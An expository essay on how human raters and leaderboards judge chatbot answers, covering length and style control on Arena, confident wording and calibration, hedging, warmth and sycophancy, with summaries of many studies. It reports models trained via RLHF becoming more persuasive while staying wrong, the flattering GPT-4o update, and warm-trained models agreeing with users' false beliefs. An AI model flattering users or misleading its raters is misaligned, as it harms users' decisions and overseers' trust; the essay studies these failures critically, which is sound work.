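Something similar can happen unintentionally in training. Ferrara and colleagues tested an existing method that penalizes length. At the strength its inventors recommended, the small model's answers shrank to 138 tokens, but 70% used Markdown, compared with 62% under ordinary training. The penalty had apparently led the model to please raters with formatting instead of length.

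Style control can also remove credit for useful content. Suppose chatbot A's long answers won more votes because they warned tenants to check the law before moving out. The formula would still attribute those extra votes to length, and chatbot B would rank higher partly because it had left out the warning.

LMSYS acknowledges this problem. Its analysis is observational, and it gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and better. It describes style control as a first step that lets people look at the effects of style and content separately. It also planned randomized trials of length and formatting. A trial that padded answers at random, without adding information, would show whether length itself increases votes, but not whether it helps readers.

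Collecting more votes won't show whether raters overvalue length. Suppose a long answer gains 0.6 in the formula. The votes would be the same if length were worthless to readers and every rater overvalued it by 0.6, if it were worth 0.6 and nobody were biased, or if it were worth 0.3 and every rater overvalued it by 0.3. Ferrara and colleagues proved for training data that votes can show how much more one rater favours a feature than another does, but not how much of a shared preference is bias. Someone has to decide how much to treat as bias, and the researchers call that decision normative.

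The same applies to a leaderboard. Style control removes all of *g*, while the ordinary ranking counts all of it as quality. The right adjustment for length is probably somewhere in between, and finding it requires evidence other than the votes. Ferrara and colleagues suggest using judgements from raters known to be unbiased, but someone would first have to show that those raters are unbiased. Measuring an outcome, as Carpenter and colleagues did by testing their students, is more direct.

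### Current practice

Leaderboards now mostly let readers choose whether to see rankings corrected for style. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. A correction that suits one task may not suit another. In August 2025 Arena made the uncorrected ranking the default for search because, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected search votes differently from ordinary chat votes.

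The site has also used the same technique to correct for biases unrelated to style. In 2026 it began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ongoing conversations. Voters in these comparisons favoured the response on the left and models made by the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Correcting for position is much less controversial than correcting for length, because being on the left doesn't make an answer more useful to the reader.

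Arena has also tried to account for substance by building a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. To measure accuracy, its researchers labelled more than 2 million factual claims from real conversations. Accuracy has a weight of 25% by default. Arena says this is enough to keep an inaccurate model off the top, and that an accurate but unhelpful model can't get there either. As of July 2026, this ranking was off unless a reader selected it, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*.

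Wu and Aji found that raters preferred polished answers with factual errors to clumsier answers. Checking claims addresses that problem, but it wouldn't catch the problem with response A, whose packing advice may all be true.

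## Confident wording

A rater who doesn't check a claim still has to decide whether to believe it, and can always see how assertively the response states it. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) scores assertiveness from 0 for hesitant or non-committal language to 1 for decisive language. "This is certainly the case" scores higher than "this might be the case", regardless of whether the claim is true.

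Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a chatbot gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence, and 80 of them are right, its confidence is well calibrated. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the mismatch by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gaps:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\right|$$

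Here *n* is the number of answers in bin *m* and *N* is the total number of answers. If half the answers are stated with 90% confidence and 70% of them are right, and the other half are stated with 60% confidence and 60% of them are right, the error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1.

Confidence can be well calibrated and still not be useful. A chatbot that is right 60% of the time and attaches "60% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but readers can't tell from its wording which answers to check. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

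Confident wording is also different from expertise. If a tenant asks whether a landlord can do something, a housing lawyer might say that it depends on the tenancy, while a neighbour who has never read a lease might say that no landlord can.

Like fluency, confidence is a weaker clue to knowledge in a chatbot than in a person. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine models multiple-choice questions and had them express how certain they were. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers that expressed doubt. A rater with no other information would do better by trusting the confident answers, but would still be wrong almost half the time.

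A response can sound certain without containing a word like "certainly". Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of a chatbot's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the chatbot or look the answer up themselves. They chose to rely on the chatbot nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident, such as "I'm certain it's", and about as often when it was plain, such as "The answer is". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

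### The errors that crowdworkers missed

Hosking and colleagues tested whether assertive wording hides mistakes. They had five models write 1,500 responses to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice. Some responses came from the ordinary prompt. For the rest, they added one of four instructions, which the raters never saw: sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic, sound authoritative and persuasive, use simple words as if to a child, or use technical language like an expert.

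Three separate groups of crowdworkers then rated the responses. One group gave overall scores from 1 to 5, another marked seven kinds of error, and the last judged assertiveness and complexity. Because the instructions might have changed how many mistakes the models really made, the researchers checked 300 of the responses themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares that each side marked as factually wrong:

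| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Across the first three rows, the crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses and the most in the cautious ones, while the researchers found the reverse. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they probably contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Complex vocabulary had little effect on how accurate the crowdworkers thought the responses were.

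The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of responses, and their median pay of over £13 an hour implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. They also missed errors they could have caught without searching, by rereading the prompt to see where a response misrepresented it. In assertive responses, the crowdworkers marked this error 2.6% of the time, while the researchers marked it 19.3% of the time. In cautious responses, the figures were 8.5% and 14.6%.

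The misplaced responses in the attention check had the opposite effect, leading crowdworkers to report extra factual errors. Crowdworkers did not report more repetition or refusals, which are easy to spot. Impressions seem to matter most for qualities that take effort to check.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), as did complexity (0.53). These correlations are weaker evidence than the error rates, because raters may like assertive responses or good responses may strike them as assertive. The question's wording makes the second explanation more plausible, since raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and good responses are usually more persuasive. The hidden instructions are better evidence about cause. Responses written under the assertive instruction scored slightly higher than the ordinary ones, and those written under the cautious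 instruction scored lowest. But the instructions changed more than tone, since the cautious one also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

The study has other limits. The models date from 2023, and current ones make fewer mistakes of this kind. The "experts" were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing. With 300 responses spread over five versions, each of the researchers' percentages is based on about 60 responses, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is roughly 6 errors versus 14. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers on assertive text is much too large to be explained by chance in a sample that small.

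### Raters punish doubt more than they reward certainty

Zhou and colleagues looked for the same bias in public collections of comparisons that developers had used to train a reward model. They counted expressions of doubt and certainty in the winning and losing responses. Doubt appeared in 5.02% of losing responses and 4.47% of winning ones, as one would expect if raters dislike it. But certainty was also slightly more common in losing responses, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so raters apparently preferred statements that expressed neither.

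The differences are small, and some hedged responses may have lost because they were worse. The reward model trained on these collections showed a much clearer pattern. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capitals with only the opening words of an answer, so it could score only the wording. Plain openings averaged 4.03, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and openings that expressed doubt −1.86. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that other reward models' accuracy in picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer expressed uncertainty.

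Not every judge dislikes hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined comparisons that the AI model GPT-4V had scored, and found 1.48 times as many hedges in the preferred responses as in rejected ones of similar length. A developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge may therefore swap a bias against hedging for a bias toward it.

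If human raters mark down doubt, training on their choices should produce more confident chatbots. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared models before and after RLHF and found that the trained versions claimed high confidence more often than their accuracy justified. Hosking and colleagues found that raters judged Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, to be more assertive than other models at the same quality score. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many ways besides their training.

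### Relying on the answer

A rater's misplaced trust affects a score, while a user's can affect a decision. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, estimated how often confident wording would lead people to accept a wrong answer. They asked models to answer exam questions and express their certainty, and counted how many of the strongly worded answers were wrong. Separately, they asked bilingual people whether they would rely on a chatbot's answer to a trivia question after seeing only its opening words, once in English and once in their other language. Multiplying the two rates gives the risk. For GPT-4o the results were:

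| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strong wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Strongly worded answers were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Estimated risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The risk of overreliance is highest in Japanese, even though GPT-4o hedged most in that language. Of the phrases it used there to show how certain it was, 59% were weak ones such as "I think". Hedges are so common in Japanese that readers discount them, and the same people relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. A rule for how raters should treat "I think" may therefore need to be adapted to each language as well as translated.

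The estimate is rough because it assumes that people trust wrong answers as readily as right ones, and it combines errors on exam questions with trust in geography answers. The English rate of 66% is also well below the roughly 90% in the earlier study by Zhou and colleagues, so the level of trust evidently depends on who takes part and how.

Longer explanations also make people more confident. Steyvers and colleagues had participants read a model's answer and estimate the chance that it was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60 at telling right answers from wrong ones, not much better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about reliability that was missing from the models' wording.

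In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. Participants gave higher estimates when the model sounded surer, which is sensible. They also gave higher estimates for long explanations than for short ones, and the lowest for a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is A". The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So length can raise a rating by making a claim seem better supported, in addition to any preference for long answers.

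Medical advice shows how little a lay reader may have to go on. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took patients' questions from an online health service and collected answers from doctors and from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Four physicians sorted the AI answers by accuracy. Lay participants who didn't know the source then judged whether each answer was valid:

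| Answer | Judged valid | Average trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 |

Participants said they were about as likely to follow the low-accuracy answers as the doctors' answers. However, they were imagining themselves as patients, and "low accuracy" included answers that most of the physicians had only marked "maybe". Participants also found the doctors' replies, which were often terse and untidy, harder to understand.

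The study did not vary how confidently the responses were worded, so its results should not be attributed to confident wording. In one example, a patient asks whether lung reduction surgery will fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor's reply begins with "No", while the AI answer suggests that surgery may help but is not guaranteed to. The study is better evidence that lay readers cannot reliably spot poor medical advice than that assertive wording misleads them.

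### Training on what raters approve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on imperfect judgements makes its wrong answers harder to catch. The model answered questions about long stories, choosing between two options and defending its choice, and wrote short programs. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a story and ten to judge a program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

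The researchers trained models with three kinds of reward. For the stories, they used one reward model based on earlier raters' judgements of similar arguments and another based on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded code that passed two simple tests, much like those their raters tended to write. They then measured how often raters approved answers that were wrong:

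| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, earlier raters' judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Anyone who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the models had improved.

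For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards only for correct answers or programs that passed every test. Raters then judged answers to a subset of 160 questions. These models did become more accurate, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than under the other rewards. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from training in general.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously criticized the design. They examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the training had cut the stories very short. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 86 to 88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the stories at all, so they had no way to detect correct answers. The model being trained therefore had little chance of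 learning to answer correctly.

The critics repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, but with full stories and a newer model that was allowed to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounted for most of the gain. They did not repeat the human ratings. They also found that problem descriptions in the programming task had been shortened, but said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

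Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that many companies shorten texts in training, and that real raters don't have time to check long documents either.

The reply is more convincing about the raters than about the chatbot. Raters who can't consult the story can reward only how good an argument sounds, and many contractors are in that position. But a chatbot can normally read the document it discusses, and when it can find the answer, answering correctly is a good way to win approval. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how far ordinary RLHF misleads people. They are more relevant to cases where neither the chatbot nor the rater has the deciding fact, such as the tenant's question, since neither knows where the tenant lives.

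### When hedging is the fault

Raters would be wrong to reward all caution, because needless doubt also fails the user. If a chatbot has good grounds for its answer and still says "maybe", the user has to look up what it already told them, or give up.

Zhou and colleagues measured this cost with a 50-round trivia game. Players saw a chatbot's answer and chose whether to rely on it. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored nothing. For one group the wording always matched the accuracy. For another, the chatbot gave five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds, and for a third it gave five right answers doubtfully. Each group started with 25 players. The table shows how often players made the right choice:

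| Chatbot's early wording | While wording was unreliable | Once it was reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Needlessly doubtful | 66% | 98% |

Players whose chatbot was reliable throughout chose correctly 97% of the time. Needless doubt did more harm than confident mistakes at first, but players recovered completely once the chatbot's wording became reliable. Players who had seen confident mistakes still chose worse after that change. They had also started to trust some of the answers the chatbot expressed doubt about, even though all of those answers were wrong.

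Vague answers differ from hedged ones, although both can look modest. A hedged answer makes a definite claim while expressing doubt, as in "probably two months, but check your lease", whereas a vague answer avoids the claim, as in "notice periods can vary". *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) treats vagueness as a clear flaw in answers to scientific questions and reports that reward models favoured vague answers more than people did.

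What deserves reward is confidence that matches the evidence. A standard way to score this is the Brier score, a penalty equal to

$$(p - y)^2$$

where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Take an answer with a 60% chance of being right. A chatbot that claims 100% confidence has an average penalty of 0.4. One that claims only 20% also averages 0.4, because it is just as far from the truth in the other direction. Claiming 60% brings the penalty down to 0.24, the lowest possible, so neither bluster nor false modesty pays.

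A reward that counts only right answers doesn't train a chatbot to signal when it is guessing. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on small models. Rewarding correctness alone left the models most overconfident, and rewards that also scored their stated confidence reduced this overconfidence. Training on true correctness, as in the comparison by Wen and colleagues, may therefore produce better answers without making their wording more trustworthy.

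Raters seldom see percentages, and nobody can judge calibration from one response, but raters can still apply the same principle to claims they can check. The best answer is right and stated plainly, followed by a right answer with needless doubt, then a wrong answer with a warning that it might be wrong, and last a wrong answer stated with confidence. When raters can't check a claim, they should give no credit for confident wording.

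They can also look at what a hedge does for the user. Three responses might tell the tenant about the Friday deadline:

- "Your landlord can't make you leave by Friday."
- "Laws vary, so you may wish to consult a professional."
- "In many places a landlord needs a court order to evict you. Whether that applies to you depends on where you live and what you signed, so check both before you pack."

The first may be right, but the tenant's message doesn't justify the certainty. The second is unlikely to be wrong, but it is nearly useless. The third gives the tenant something to act on and identifies the facts that could change the answer.

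How much doubt a response should express also depends on the stakes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a chatbot built for entertainment can use more confident wording than one used for critical work. In high-stakes subjects, though, a rater may need an expert or a fact-checking tool to tell real doubts from needless hedging.

When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the explanation's wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. But their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate, because most of them didn't know the subject well enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Admitting uncertainty helps most when the user can consult another source.

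## Warmth and agreement

Response A opens with sympathy, which is only one of several qualities that people have in mind when they call a response warm. These qualities affect ratings differently, and not all of them help the user:

| Quality | What it does | Example for the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | Sounds friendly | "Thanks so much for reaching out, I'm really happy to help!" |
| Empathy | Shows an understanding of the user's position | "Friday is very soon, and you may not know yet where you'd sleep on Saturday." |
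| Validation | Treats the user's feeling or view as reasonable | "It makes sense to take a deadline from your landlord seriously." |
| Sycophancy | Agrees or flatters at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests | "You're being so responsible, and you're right that you have to go." |

The first sentence could open a reply to anybody, but the second depends on the tenant's message and would not suit someone who already has a new flat. The second shows what psychologists call cognitive empathy, which means understanding what someone thinks or feels. Affective empathy means sharing the feeling, as in "I'm so anxious for you."

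Validation and sycophancy are the hardest to tell apart because both express approval. The difference is whether the facts support it. One way to check is to change the user's view and keep the facts the same. Suppose the tenant had written that they planned to ignore the landlord, and the chatbot had praised that plan just as warmly. Its approval would depend on the tenant's opinion rather than on housing law. A rater who sees only one response can't make this comparison, so they can easily mistake sycophancy for validation.

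A sycophantic response can even contradict the user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues use "social sycophancy" to mean excessive affirmation of a user's actions, outlook or self-image. If someone writes that they think they did something wrong, the reply "You did what's right for you" disagrees with them but still tells them what they probably hope to hear. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), they also say that a response can affirm a user's view merely by offering suggestions without questioning it. Response A does this when it explains what to pack first.

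### Friendliness alone

To find out what a friendly tone does, researchers have to vary it separately from everything else. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had 58 people chat with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, history, healthy living or relationships. Instructions to the model set its warmth and its competence to low, medium or high, in all nine combinations. Another 57 people used versions that varied in the two kinds of empathy. The table shows how far ratings on seven-point scales rose between the lowest and highest level of each quality:

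| Quality varied | Usefulness | Trust | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.0 | 2.3 | no clear effect |
| Warmth | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Affective empathy | no clear effect | no clear effect | 0.5 |

Changing the chatbot's competence affected its usefulness ratings almost six times as much as changing its warmth did. But the ranges of competence and warmth aren't directly comparable, because a chatbot instructed to be barely capable is much worse than a curt one. Most responses that raters compare today come from competent models, and between two of those, an extra half point for warmth could decide which one wins. Raising warmth from medium to high added little trust or usefulness.

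The researchers found no sign that warmth helped competent versions more than incompetent ones. If it helps both equally, a chatbot that answers badly can gain about as much trust by being friendly as one that answers well.

The results for empathy are more encouraging. Participants rated the chatbot as more useful when it showed that it understood them, but not when it claimed to share their feelings. Showing understanding usually means drawing on something in the user's message, which also helps the response fit the user's situation. However, the study measured only participants' impressions, and most participants were young, with an average age of about 21.

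Extra trust does no harm when the chatbot is right, so *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) looked at what people did when it was wrong. The 199 participants got six tricky factual questions with a chatbot's answer to each, three right and three wrong. Some saw neutral answers, and others saw the same answers with emojis, emotional words and an opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could look things up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

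Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked an answer. Checking seemed to be mostly a matter of habit, since 82 participants visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none. Those who generally trusted chatbots checked less. Warmth also had no significant effect on how many questions people got right. But when the chatbot was wrong, its warm version roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose the same answer, with a margin of error running from almost no effect to nearly a fourfold increase.

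Yazan and colleagues emphasize that this result was significant only for wrong answers, but their estimate for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed the usual threshold. A simpler interpretation is that warmth makes people somewhat more likely to agree with a chatbot in general, which hurts them only when it is wrong. The experiment may understate the effect, because participants found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm (4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the warm one). Only seven people mentioned tone when explaining how they decided whether to trust the answers, and four of them held it against the chatbot.

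### Taking the user's side

In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They collected responses from 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, and had an AI judge mark whether each response affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, since one of the human rates behind it is zero.

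That zero comes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a quarrel. The researchers picked 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also affirmed 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. People affirmed the user in 39% of ordinary requests for advice, and the researchers acknowledge that a higher rate on these requests isn't always harmful. Companies have since replaced many of these models, so the percentages may not describe current ones.

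The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what that person had done. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The second varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. The table shows the difference that an approving reply made on seven-point scales:

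| Participants' rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated approving replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and were more willing to return to it with similar questions. But approving replies also left them less willing to apologize or change their behaviour. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Participants often described the approving chatbots as "objective" or "fair", so they evidently didn't recognize the flattery.

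A warm tone, by contrast, had no significant effect on the quality rating, on how strongly participants felt they were in the right, or on their willingness to make amends. Kadambi and colleagues found a small effect of warmth on usefulness, but their participants compared many versions of a chatbot, while each participant in this study read a single reply. Together, the two studies suggest that some of the apparent preference for warm responses is a preference for agreement. Correcting leaderboard votes for emotional tone might therefore leave most of the effect of agreement in place.

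It is less certain that approval made participants' judgement worse. In the imagined conflicts, outsiders had at least decided that the person was at fault. For the real conflicts, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, according to the 2025 version of the paper, and heard only one side, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The ratings therefore can't show how much people rewarded approval and how much they punished criticism. The researchers measured intentions right after a single exchange, and people may have behaved differently after more time to think.

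Even so, these results show a weakness in first-party ratings. The participants in the third experiment knew their own conflict better than any third-party rater could, but they also had a stake in the verdict. Third-party raters have less reason to enjoy hearing that the user was right, so they may be better at noticing undeserved approval.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 got through the company's checks.

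OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI believes the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

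Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their feedback and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers who had chatted with it said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

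OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few people's impressions, even though the numbers were good. It launched the update and later called that the wrong decision. The release began on April 24 and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Besides flattering people, the update had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

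The A/B tests couldn't have revealed the problem by counting approval, because users' approval was part of the problem. Each user also saw only their own conversations, where the model's agreement may have seemed deserved. The testers had the advantage of talking to the model at length about many subjects. OpenAI has since promised to give testers' impressions more weight, test for sycophancy before each release, and block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good.

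OpenAI wrote this account itself, within a week, and gave no figures. It had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up button. The account is better evidence about the review process, because it shows that a model can do well on ordinary measures of user satisfaction and still be one its developer soon considers unfit for release.

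### Training a model to sound warm

OpenAI's update rewarded the model for pleasing people. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that changing only a model's tone to be warmer can also make it less accurate. The study first appeared in 2025, and *Nature* published the final version in April 2026.

Researchers took about 3,700 chatbot responses from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, to write like the rewritten responses. They tested the original and warm versions of the models on questions with known answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

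The original models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 35% of the questions, depending on the subject. The warm versions made 7.4 percentage points more errors on average, with the largest increase in medicine, at 8.6 points. The researchers then added a sentence or two to the questions, to imitate what people tell a chatbot about themselves:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
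|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the chatbot | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages and presumably reflects the models and questions with the worst results.

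In one of the researchers' examples, a user says that they feel down and believe the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees. Other failures are less blatant. When asked about the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, most models call it a hoax, but a warm one may call coughing an "interesting response", according to *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's web page about the study.

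Several checks point to warmth as the cause. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which scored lower on the knowledge test. Their responses were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the extra errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Most importantly, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, and these models stayed roughly as accurate as the originals or became more accurate. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it to be, also increased errors, but the effect was weaker and less consistent.

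The explanation may lie in the human writing models learn from. People who want to seem kind often soften the truth, especially with someone who is upset, so a model that learns to sound kind may learn to do the same. The researchers also suggest that raters may reward warmth over correctness when the two conflict. They didn't test this, and their warmth training used no ratings. They note that real products may use more careful training, and that messages combining sadness, a false belief and a factual question may be rare.

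Training a model to change its tone can also change the content of its responses. Raters aren't wrong to prefer the warmer of two equally accurate responses. But if the company then trains the model to be warmer, its later responses may be less accurate, particularly for users who are already struggling.

### The value of feeling heard

Warmth still has value. People who tell someone about a loss or a fright often want to feel heard, and feeling heard can help them even if they get no useful advice.

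Chatbots seem to be good at coming across as compassionate. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which a total of 556 people read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from a person and one from GPT-4. In the first two experiments, the human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten writers. In the other two, they came from volunteers trained to answer a crisis line. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate in every experiment and also preferred them, even when labels identified the AI.

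These participants were third-party raters, but Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite another study that asked the recipients themselves. AI replies made recipients feel more heard than human replies did, but believing that a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard. When the labels were accurate, recipients felt about equally heard by both. Third-party raters may therefore overestimate how much better an AI comforts people who know they are talking to one. Matching human replies is still a good result, because an AI is available at any hour. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also cite a study in which people benefited from talking about their feelings for 25 minutes whether they thought their partner was a person or an AI.

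Ratings of compassion also do not clearly separate empathy from agreement. In their last experiment, Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked how far each reply conveyed understanding, validation and caring. They found that these qualities partly explained why the AI seemed more compassionate. Their validation questions covered both agreeing with the person and accepting their feelings. A reply that wrongly told someone they had done nothing to upset a friend could therefore score higher than a kind reply that acknowledged their part in the quarrel.

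Empathy can also help people act on advice, although raters may not notice. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, built three versions of a chatbot that coached people to exercise more. One was instructed not to show empathy, one showed as much as GPT-4o normally does, and one used techniques from healthcare professionals. In a 21-person pilot study, participants generally found the non-empathetic version more enjoyable and satisfying. The researchers don't consider this conclusive, because only eight people used that version and four used the standard one.

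They then ran a six-week study in which participants switched versions every week. The non-empathetic chatbot again had slightly higher average ratings for enjoyment (3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for the most empathetic version) and usefulness, but the differences weren't significant. Many participants didn't notice that the chatbot's empathy had changed.

Their answers about exercise, however, favored the most empathetic version. Participants' intention to follow the advice and their confidence that they could do so rose faster with that version than with the non-empathetic one. Of the 18 people who dropped out, nine had last talked to the non-empathetic version and three to the most empathetic one. But participants' reported step counts didn't differ significantly between the versions, and only 13 of the original 33 people provided enough data for the main analysis. With so few people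 and so many measures, some of these results could easily be due to chance.

The coaching study raises the possibility that raters can undervalue empathy as well as overvalue it, but it is too small to show that empathy works or that people would rather do without it. Someone who wants to walk more, for example, may judge a coaching chatbot by its exercise tips and ignore the encouraging remark that gets them to go for a walk.

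### When warmth is part of the answer

Warmth is part of fit when it helps the particular user. It may offer comfort they want, make bad news easier to take in, or encourage them to mention a fact they were embarrassed about. The right amount depends on the person. One participant in the coaching study enjoyed the empathetic version on ordinary days but found its reflective questions overwhelming when very stressed.

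Warmth substitutes for fit when it takes the place of something the user needed. A rater can test for this by ignoring the kind sentences and judging what remains. Without its sympathy, response A is only packing advice, so the sympathy made it harder to notice that the response never asked a question it needed to ask. Response B would be better with the empathetic sentence about Saturday night, because the tenant would feel understood and still learn what to check.

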